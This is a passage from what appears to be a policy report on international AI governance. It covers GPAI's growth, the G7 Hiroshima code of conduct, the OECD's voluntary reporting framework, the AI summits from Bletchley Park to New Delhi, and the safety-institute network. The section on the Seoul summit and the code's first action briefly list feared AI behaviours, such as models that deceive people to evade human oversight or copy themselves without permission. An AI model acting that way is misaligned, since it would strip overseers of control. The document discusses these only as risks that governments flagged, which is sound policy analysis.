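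Two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined the Global Partnership on AI in February 2026. Neither is African or poor. The Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) announced Malta's acceptance on 13 February. Saudi Arabia's acceptance followed on 21 February, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Both countries had already adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

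The fee has fallen by nearly two-thirds, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to joining. The entry conditions may matter more. The alternative text that India, Senegal and Serbia accepted is no longer on the OECD's list, and many African governments have few AI specialists to nominate.

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission is hard to reconcile with the shared democratic values on which the founders based GPAI. The Government of Slovenia (2024) still described GPAI as cooperation among "like-minded partners". Yet every existing member had to accept that Saudi Arabia met the human rights condition for joining. The members seem to have judged the kingdom more by the text it had signed and its work on AI policy than by its political system.

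GPAI has had limited success in isolating China, if that was the American aim. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia, were among the 29 countries that signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation in July 2026. GPAI's rules do not prevent its members from joining a rival body.

### What it has produced

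Since the merger, GPAI has mostly produced information and guidance for governments. The summary of the February 2026 ministers' meeting (GPAI, 2026) lists work on a larger database of AI policies, new data on computing capacity and investment, and studies of AI agents and AI in agriculture. GPAI is also helping improve the scheme through which developers report on the G7's code of conduct.

Some of this work is already available to users. The AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments find gaps in their policies, was still under development in February. By November, the joint website's menu, as it appears on the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, linked to the toolkit, a monitor of AI incidents and a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy.

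GPAI's contribution to this work is hard to judge. The OECD had started its policy observatory in 2020 and published a framework for comparing tools in 2021, three years before the merger, and it would probably have continued both without GPAI. The partnership does give Brazil, India and the other non-OECD members a say in the work programme that they lacked when the OECD did this work alone.

None of these projects restricts what a company may build or release. GPAI has also not become the AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that Canada and France first proposed, and the UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI.

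### Did being small and similar help?

The G7 countries were all rich democracies, but they did not have similar views on regulation, which mattered more for GPAI. The United States had a different interest from the others in how far an international body should guide AI policy, because so many of the leading AI companies were American.

Founding the partnership was not especially quick either. Canada and France took 24 months to go from their first statement to a launch, as long as UNESCO's 193 members took to produce their recommendation on AI ethics. The comparison is rough, because founding an organisation is harder than writing a text. Still, most of the G7 supported the plan by May 2019, and the last member's objections delayed it by another year.

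Excluding China helped overcome those objections. Kratsios could present GPAI as a democratic answer to China, an argument that would have made no sense if China had been a founder. The United States might not have joined a wider group at all.

The six willing G7 countries could also have started GPAI without the United States and invited it to join later on their terms, as supporters of sequential admission recommend. Instead, they accepted a weaker role for GPAI before it existed. This brought in the country with the most important AI companies, but it left the experts and governments with different ideas of what the partnership was for. Starting without the United States might not have prevented this disagreement, because some European governments also wanted to keep policymaking out of GPAI.

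Wyckoff sees small, like-minded groups more favourably, arguing that they can move quickly and provide the basis for wider agreements, and that GPAI shows inclusiveness can come later. He considers the merged partnership diverse enough to answer criticism that it is exclusive, but still "small enough to be agile and get things done".

The growth to 29 members supports him on inclusiveness, although joining committed governments to very little. The evidence for agility is weaker. GPAI was smallest in its first years, when it struggled to produce useful work, and in 2023 its members could not agree on how to renew its secretariat. It became more productive after it grew to 44 countries and could rely on the OECD's staff and budget. Having a permanent staff and steady funding seems to have mattered more than having few members.

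## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, while GPAI's members disagreed about its secretariat, the G7's own ministers took up generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Within about five months of their Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

### From the summit to the code

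At their May 2023 meeting, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process, a working group that would cooperate with the OECD and GPAI. The mandate, which Kirton (2025) reprints in *G7 AI Governance*, calls only for "discussions on generative AI" by the end of the year and does not mention a code of conduct.

Japan, which held the presidency, planned to give ministers a draft code in September and to consult companies, academics and governments outside the G7 on 9 October, according to Access Partnership's *Japan’s plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*. The ministers met online on 7 September and adopted a statement. The meeting lasted one hour, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, so officials had presumably settled the wording beforehand. The leaders published the code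 and a set of guiding principles on 30 October. If Japan kept to its timetable, it consulted outsiders only three weeks before publication.

On 1 December the ministers met online again and combined the texts into one policy package (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting*, 2023), which the leaders then endorsed. The eleven October principles applied only to developers. The December version extended them to everyone who builds or uses AI and added a twelfth on responsible use.

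### What developers should do

The code turns the eleven October principles into actions and adds detail:

| | Action | Examples of what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, assess and reduce risks before and during deployment | Inside and outside testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) |
| 2 | Deal with flaws and misuse after release | Rewards for people who report flaws |
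| 3 | Publish what a system can and cannot do | A report for each significant new release |
| 4 | Share information and report incidents | Exchanges with other developers, governments and researchers |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | Regular updates and staff training |
| 6 | Invest in security | Protection of model files, including against insiders |
| 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content | Watermarks, where technically feasible |
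| 8 | Give priority to research on safety and social risks | Work on reducing bias and misinformation |
| 9 | Develop AI for global problems | Climate, health and education |
| 10 | Support international technical standards | Help with writing them, and use of them |
| 11 | Manage data and protect personal data and intellectual property | Checks on the quality of training data |

The first action matters most for frontier AI. It lists dangers that developers should consider, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Neither the OECD principles nor UNESCO's recommendation is as specific about these risks.

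The code leaves the hard decisions to the developer. It sets no threshold above which a company must have outsiders test a model, and no level of risk at which the company must stop training or withhold a release. It states in one general sentence that systems are unacceptable if they pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but each company judges whether its own system does.

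The fourth action is similarly open-ended. Developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones, as *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) notes. The code does not name an office to receive this information or set a deadline for sending it.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) counted 12 public disclosure requirements in the G7 code and 9 in a voluntary code that Canada issued the same year as the G7's. Seven of the G7 requirements concern the model itself, and five concern its use after release. None concerns the data, labour or computing power used to build it. By this count, a developer could meet all 12 without publishing anything specific about its training data.

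The G7 also dropped some subjects it had covered before. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender. Kirton counts 24 commitments on AI from the 2018 Charlevoix summit, including eight on gender equality.

### Why agreement came quickly

The G7 agreed on its code of conduct in five months, while the OECD took 12 months to agree on its principles and UNESCO took 24 to agree on its recommendation. The G7's text is also more detailed on frontier risks than either. This is better evidence for the advantages of small groups than anything in the OECD's or GPAI's history. But the same seven countries could not agree on the Franco-Canadian panel in 2019, so their small number and similarity cannot fully explain the G7's later success.

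Japan had more reason than most G7 presidencies to push for a result. It had been proposing AI principles to the group since the Takamatsu meeting in 2016, and it would hand the chair and any unfinished work to Italy on 31 December 2023.

OECD staff also helped by surveying the seven governments and reporting to the September meeting on the opportunities and risks that most concerned them. The ministers could therefore start from points they already agreed on and from the OECD principles that their governments had all accepted in 2019.

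The drafters also had a recent model for the code. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commitments covered outside testing, insider threats, watermarking and public reports on what systems can do. Their wording is so close to the code's that the drafters very probably used it. The United States was therefore considering a code that its own companies had already accepted in large part.

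Perhaps the biggest reason is that the code required almost nothing of the governments that adopted it. They addressed it to companies and made it voluntary for them. The EU could keep negotiating its AI Act, the United States could continue without such a law, and the code explicitly let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. When *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* appeared in February 2024, developers had signed up to commitments in their own countries but not to the G7 code.

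The agreement on these terms shows that a small group can write a detailed text quickly. It is much weaker evidence that its members could have agreed as quickly on duties for themselves.

### The reporting framework

The G7 took nearly three times as long to start collecting reports on the code as it had taken to write it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers promised to monitor how organisations applied the code. They asked the OECD to design the monitoring mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer, the G7 settled the final version in December, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on its website on 7 February 2025, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code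 of Conduct* (2025).

The main independent study is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) They describe a form with 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and protects information
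- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it tells users that content comes from AI
- what safety research it does or pays for
- how it supports wider human interests

The G7's chosen method of monitoring advanced AI developers was open only to organisations from an OECD country, a GPAI country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China is none of these, so developers based there could not take part.

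According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions, and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests to that itself, and the OECD then publishes the report in full.

An organisation that commits to the code and completes a report may appear on a public list under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that being listed does not mean it endorses the organisation or certifies its compliance. It may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. However, OECD staff do not verify reports, and the scheme has no inspections like the FATF's, so someone else would have to discover the problem first.

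The rules also require a new report at least every 12 months. None of the organisations that reported by April 2025 published another until October 2026. The rule has applied only lightly so far, but the delay does not show that the organisations were careless, because the OECD was replacing the form for much of that time.

### Who reports

Thirteen companies promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application*. By the end of April 2025, twelve of them and seven other organisations had sent reports. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names all 19. Amazon, the thirteenth company, sent its report in October, and 25 organisations reported in total that year.

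The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, and published the first 31 reports on 2 October. Four more had appeared by the end of November. The OECD's public list shows how the best-known developers have taken part:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
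| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged to |
| Mistral AI | No | No, but pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Developers based in China | No (not eligible) | No |

The companies behind the strongest American models report, which is a real achievement for a voluntary scheme. Meta and xAI have not joined them, and neither the G7 nor the OECD can require them to.

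About five of the 31 reports came from companies known for developing leading general-purpose models, so the total is a poor guide to how much frontier AI the scheme covers. Others came from organisations such as the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory, a South Korean school. This mix is partly deliberate, because the OECD (2026) designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI but don't develop it.

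Participation seems to depend a good deal on who holds the presidency. No French organisation reported in 2025. In 2026, when France was in the chair and hosted the launch, French organisations supplied nine of the 31 reports. Japan, where the code originated, had supplied nine of the first 24. No British or Italian organisation appears on the list in either year, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy was in the chair when the G7 designed the framework. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company's report counts as American.)

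By the launch in May, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new form, but only about twenty of them had done so by the end of November. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but later said it would include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

### What the answers contain

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They also surveyed people who work on AI, receiving 110 responses, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify".

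The reports varied so much that they were hard to compare. Anthropic's was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to Bogen and colleagues. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular systems, and one concentrated on a specific model. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete.

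A short report that links to a detailed safety document may tell an expert more than a long one. But most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether the measures worked.

Part of the problem was that many questions on the form were effectively about whether an organisation did something, not how. The companies' own choices also contributed. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the firms under the most public scrutiny, which could have answered in the most detail, may have given less and preferred to direct readers to documents they control.

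Companies may also have good reasons to resist anything stricter. Bogen and colleagues recount that when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the organisations, they heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. With a ranking, the best firms would benefit more from good practice, but the others would be exposed and could leave, since the scheme is voluntary.

Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the form can push an organisation to clarify who is responsible for what and to find gaps in its policies, and that business customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier. These gains are plausible, especially for firms with little experience of managing AI risk, but they are less relevant to the dangers at the top of the code's list.

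Version 2.0 fixes some of the problems with the form. It adds tick-boxes to several written questions, so readers can now count the answers, and it distinguishes between those who develop models and those who use them. It also asks about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. All of these figures rely on the organisations' own reports.

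*Unmitigated?* (2026) observes that the G7's reporting form still does not require organisations to state which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. The paper also examined public reporting by the world's 100 largest companies. It found that 71 described some measures against AI risks but rarely tied a measure to a specific risk, so the weakness extends well beyond the G7's scheme.

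The EU now has binding rules that cover many of the same subjects. A French research centre, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the questions concern subjects the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company that complies with EU law can reuse its paperwork, which reduces the work of reporting. For the same reason, its report may add little to what European regulators can already demand, except that the public can read it.

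### Friends without votes

In May 2024, Japan set up a Friends Group for countries that support what its organisers call the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process. The G7 did not admit new members to the process itself. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida presented the group at an OECD ministers' meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the number of countries and regions in it at more than 49. Most were OECD members at first, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

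It has since spread further, and by March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had 66 countries and regions as members, plus 38 partner organisations, including AI companies, UN bodies and campaign groups (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). India, Argentina, Brunei and Cambodia had joined by May 2025, according to the membership list in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

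Joining the Friends Group requires little of a government. It can decide how to use the principles at home, attend meetings, exchange information and offer to run a project. It does not get a vote on the code, which remains a G7 text, or control over the reporting framework, which the OECD runs. Under the original rules, joining also did not make a country's companies eligible to report. Firms in Cambodia and Vietnam could not report, although both governments had joined, because neither country belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the OECD Recommendation on AI.

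Japan has kept a central role. In July 2025, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's communications minister, chaired both the group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee (Teramura and Iida, 2025, *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*). This helped to coordinate the two bodies and gave Japan's government, which had started the process, much of the influence over it.

The Hiroshima Process Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) that ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave speeches and the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 of its reporting framework. The group had no power to approve or block that revision.

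It did agree on an action plan for 2026, whose projects are all voluntary:

- The OECD, Japan and Thailand would hold workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework.
- Singapore and Japan would extend a comparison between the code and the AI guidelines of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
- The World Bank and Japan would run courses on AI skills and infrastructure.
- SaferAI, a European non-profit group, would hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI.

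The plan's main text names only four governments as project leaders: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. Companies are much more prominent. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among those leading seminars or sharing information on AI governance, so some of the firms that the code is meant to guide also help teach governments about it. These companies know the subject, and poorer countries may well find the training useful. But several entries in the plan's annex mainly describe what a company already does. Anthropic's lists its existing safety publications, and Autodesk's mentions free software for students.

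Unlike countries in the FATF's regional bodies, members of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group don't have to accept inspections or risk being blacklisted. This probably explains why the group could grow so quickly, and why its growth is weak evidence of how many governments would accept a stricter code.

### Scoring the G7's promises

The G7 Research Group, which Kirton directs, counts what leaders promise at each summit and later checks whether they did it. The number of promises on AI has gone up and down:

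| Summit | AI commitments | Compliance with the one assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 100% |
| United States, 2020 | 0 | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Not assessed |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 70, including quantum technology | Not assessed |

The commitments also shifted away from risk. According to Kirton, 21 of the 24 commitments in 2018 dealt with risks. The leaders' 2025 AI statement contained 47 commitments, mostly about adopting AI and benefiting from it, and only eight recognised any risk.

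To score a commitment, the group's analysts look at what each member has done since the summit and give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, 50 × (average + 1), so partial compliance by every member would score 50%. The 94% for 2021 would result if seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) complied fully and the other partly.

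Average compliance with the G7's AI commitments is 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. The 92% comes from only four of the 57 commitments leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024, and the group chose which ones to assess. The figures therefore do not support Kirton's broad conclusion that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

The four commitments were also easy to keep. They included the vague promise from Biarritz and one to rally partners around GPAI's approach. The Charlevoix commitment, which had the lowest score, concerned training for workers, including women and underrepresented groups. For 2023 the analysts assessed the instruction to set up the Hiroshima process, and all the members scored 100% because their ministers held the talks. The code came later and applies to companies, so that score does not measure whether anyone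 follows it.

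## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

The United Kingdom invited China to its two-day AI safety summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code of conduct. Other summits followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Each host decided whom to invite, so the summits were also exclusive forums, but the guests were not all like-minded states. The summits are therefore a useful comparison for the claim that similar governments agree faster.

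### The decision to invite China

The UK's invitation to China became public in September 2023, while the British government was accusing China of running a spy in Parliament (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*).

A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the choice in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), arguing that a serious AI strategy must at least try to involve every leading AI power. This is close to Naím's argument for choosing members by their effect on a problem rather than their similarity to one another.

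Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) gave further reasons. China had written detailed AI regulations of its own, and its uses of AI illustrated some of the risks. Several G7 leaders also planned to stay away, so Chinese attendance would make the summit look more important. (That last reason has more to do with British prestige than with safety.)

Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wanted him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit and work with allies. She wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. The government's own strategy papers described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and the United States had just tightened controls on sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

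Truss's objection would matter a great deal for a treaty that limited what states could build, because a state that cheated could gain an advantage. It matters little for a general statement, which contains almost no commitments a government could break. Sharing technical secrets poses a different risk, because a rival could misuse them without breaking any promise.

The final list of 28 countries and the EU included the whole G7, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and three African states, but not Russia. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted criticism of its "narrow cast list".

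### Two agreements in two days

All 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or failures of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The governments at the AI Safety Summit promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. No government had to test or restrict a model. The most concrete result was a plan for an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that every country had agreed to nominate experts.

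Countries agreed on the declaration quickly. Britain published its objectives for the summit on 4 September, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the declaration followed 58 days later. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and officials may have started on the text before September. Even counting from June, a group four times the size of the G7, including China, took about as long to agree on the declaration as the G7 took to agree on its code, although the code is much more detailed.

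On the second day a smaller group agreed on a plan for testing models. It consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the EU and ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under the plan, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure that outside experts tested frontier models before and after release. They would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and share results where it was safe.

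Sunak credited this agreement to "like-minded governments". China's part in the day is unclear. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) cites China's science ministry as saying that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended the meeting, although Britain did not list him. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. The Chinese ministry would not say why it did not back the testing plan, so it is unclear whether Britain excluded China or China declined to join.

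Some accounts confuse the two agreements. Cuéllar (2023), who attended the summit, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed the commitment on testing before release. The four countries endorsed only the declaration, and the official statement on testing does not list any of them as participants.

Participants also discussed tougher ideas, such as that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it and that governments should test models early in training, but put them off to later summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

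### Seoul: more detail, without China's signature

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, again with two groups of participants. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan issued a declaration supporting the G7's code and a network of safety institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) contains all the texts.

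The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and gave examples of what might count:

- meaningful help for terrorists or other non-state groups in making chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people
- copying or adapting itself without human permission

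They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Sixteen companies, some from China and the Middle East, also promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models.

China joined the ministers' talks but did not sign (Landi, 2024, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*). The summits may have lost the support of a major power because the commitments had become more specific. But India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed, so a fairly mixed group could still agree on more than generalities.

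### Paris: China signs, the United States and Britain refuse

France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted the agenda towards investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that organisations wanting to present work on security threats had to hire rooms in nearby hotels, and that the organisers put the discussion of Bengio's newly finished report in a back room.

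The leaders' statement was titled "Statement on inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw a leaked draft, found no firm commitments in it and only a passing allusion to the aims of Bletchley Park. The threshold proposals that ministers had wanted for Paris evidently did not feature prominently.

Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 58 countries, including China and India, endorsed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not.

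Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The American reasons are harder to establish. The Times reported that the United States had asked France to leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. Many observers attributed the American refusal to the text's language on diversity and inclusion. Nawar thinks Washington saw the text as an opening for international limits on its freedom to regulate. The Americans probably did not refuse because the text was too weak on AI safety, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about that subject.

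### New Delhi: who endorsed the text and what it asks of them

India held the fourth summit in February 2026. Published totals for its declaration differ because governments kept joining:

- On 21 February India announced 88 endorsements, from 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.
- The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.
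- By 24 February there were 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

In the end, 89 countries and two organisations endorsed the text, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

It commits them to very little. In most sections the governments "take note" of a voluntary project, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a collection of successful uses of AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" do not appear. In the section on secure AI, the governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and refer to a shared library of tools and benchmarks.

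Governments had settled almost all of the summit declaration before they arrived. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the adopted text. India published the declaration a day later than expected, so the last days were probably spent collecting endorsements.

In New Delhi, AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages that developers have neglected. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said that people in the corridors had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

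### Did wider attendance weaken the safety content?

The main texts compare as follows, leaving out the EU and international organisations:

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
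| Frontier risk | Possible catastrophic harm | Plan for thresholds of severe risk | Passing allusion in the leaked draft | Not mentioned |

The safety content fell as the number of countries rose, as expected given the trade-off between breadth and depth. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developers and care more about access to AI than about safety, and access is the main subject of the New Delhi text.

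Governments named catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park even though China was present. Of the 28 countries that did so, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text (Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the embassy's list). Those 26 had already accepted stronger language than New Delhi's.

The G7's own commitments on AI also moved away from risk between 2018 and 2025. The group admitted no new members in that period, so wider attendance cannot explain the change.

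Politics explains more of the change, but changes of government are only part of the reason. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration opposed heavy regulation and central oversight of AI. But Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout, and his government changed the agenda. Britain's new Labour government complained that the Paris text did too little on security. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the outcome to a wider shift in priorities towards accelerating AI, which he admits he and others had underestimated.

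Broad participation may still have mattered in New Delhi, where the host wanted as many endorsements as possible. Nobody can separate its effect from that of US resistance, because the United States would probably have resisted stronger language in a small group as well.

### The network of safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. Britain launched the first at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to link such institutes, which might share information about models, monitor incidents and write tests together. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported plans for a first meeting in San Francisco later that year.

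The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. Germany and Italy had signed the text agreed in Seoul but did not join as separate members. China was not a member, though several Chinese organisations did similar work.

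#### Why a smaller group

Testing AI models seems to favour a small membership more than writing principles does. Companies have to give the testers access to models, sometimes before release. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and its results may show an attacker where the model's safeguards are weak. The work also needs specialists, and few governments employ them.

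Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three groups that might write safety standards:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten Seoul countries and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High |
| The AI committee of the main international standards bodies | Low | High | Low |

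These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements. The committee in the last row had 39 participating countries in 2024, and such bodies typically revise a standard only every five years. Fort would give each group different work. The Seoul countries could agree on safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will accept. A group that included China could plan responses to incidents, because such plans could build trust. The broad committee could handle shared terms and technical connections between systems.

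Fort also warns that China might reject standards it did not help write. The small group could then produce good tests quickly and still have no influence over Chinese developers.

#### Joint tests and a new name

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The main aim was to find out whether different institutes would get comparable results, since small differences in method can change a model's score. A later exercise compared safeguards across ten languages, and in 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents.

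The first two exercises used models whose files developers had already released, so the testers had no unreleased model to protect. Chinese institutes could have taken part in much of this work without learning a company's secrets. The more sensitive testing involved only the British and American institutes, which in late 2024 jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The need for secrecy is therefore a better justification for that partnership than for limiting the network to ten members.

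Political change also affected the institutes. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fits its work, which is largely comparing and improving evaluation methods. That work may have lasted because it is technical and does not require members to regulate anything.

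### What the summits add to the argument about speed

Similarity among countries seems to have made little difference to whether they could agree on a declaration of principles. The 28 countries at Bletchley Park, including China and the United States, agreed quickly on a general text. Fifteen months later in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a text drafted by France, their close ally, while China signed it. Similarity did help with the testing plan and the network of safety institutes, where members had to trust one another with information.

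An election can also change a member's outlook, so a group that admits countries for their shared views has no guarantee that they will still agree a year later. The United States moved a long way from the Seoul texts in less than nine months.

The summits also had a procedural advantage over the G7. A summit host can publish a declaration with whichever governments are willing to sign, so it rarely has to wait for all of them to agree. The G7 could not adopt the Franco-Canadian panel in 2019 because the United States objected. The Paris summit still issued its declaration after the United States and Britain refused to sign, but without the backing of either country.

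## The G7 and frontier models in 2026

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days before the summit, the American company Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models for every customer, after the US government ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. The G7's code of conduct deals with how companies should develop such models, but at Évian the members other than the United States also had to worry about whether they could use them.

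### The American order

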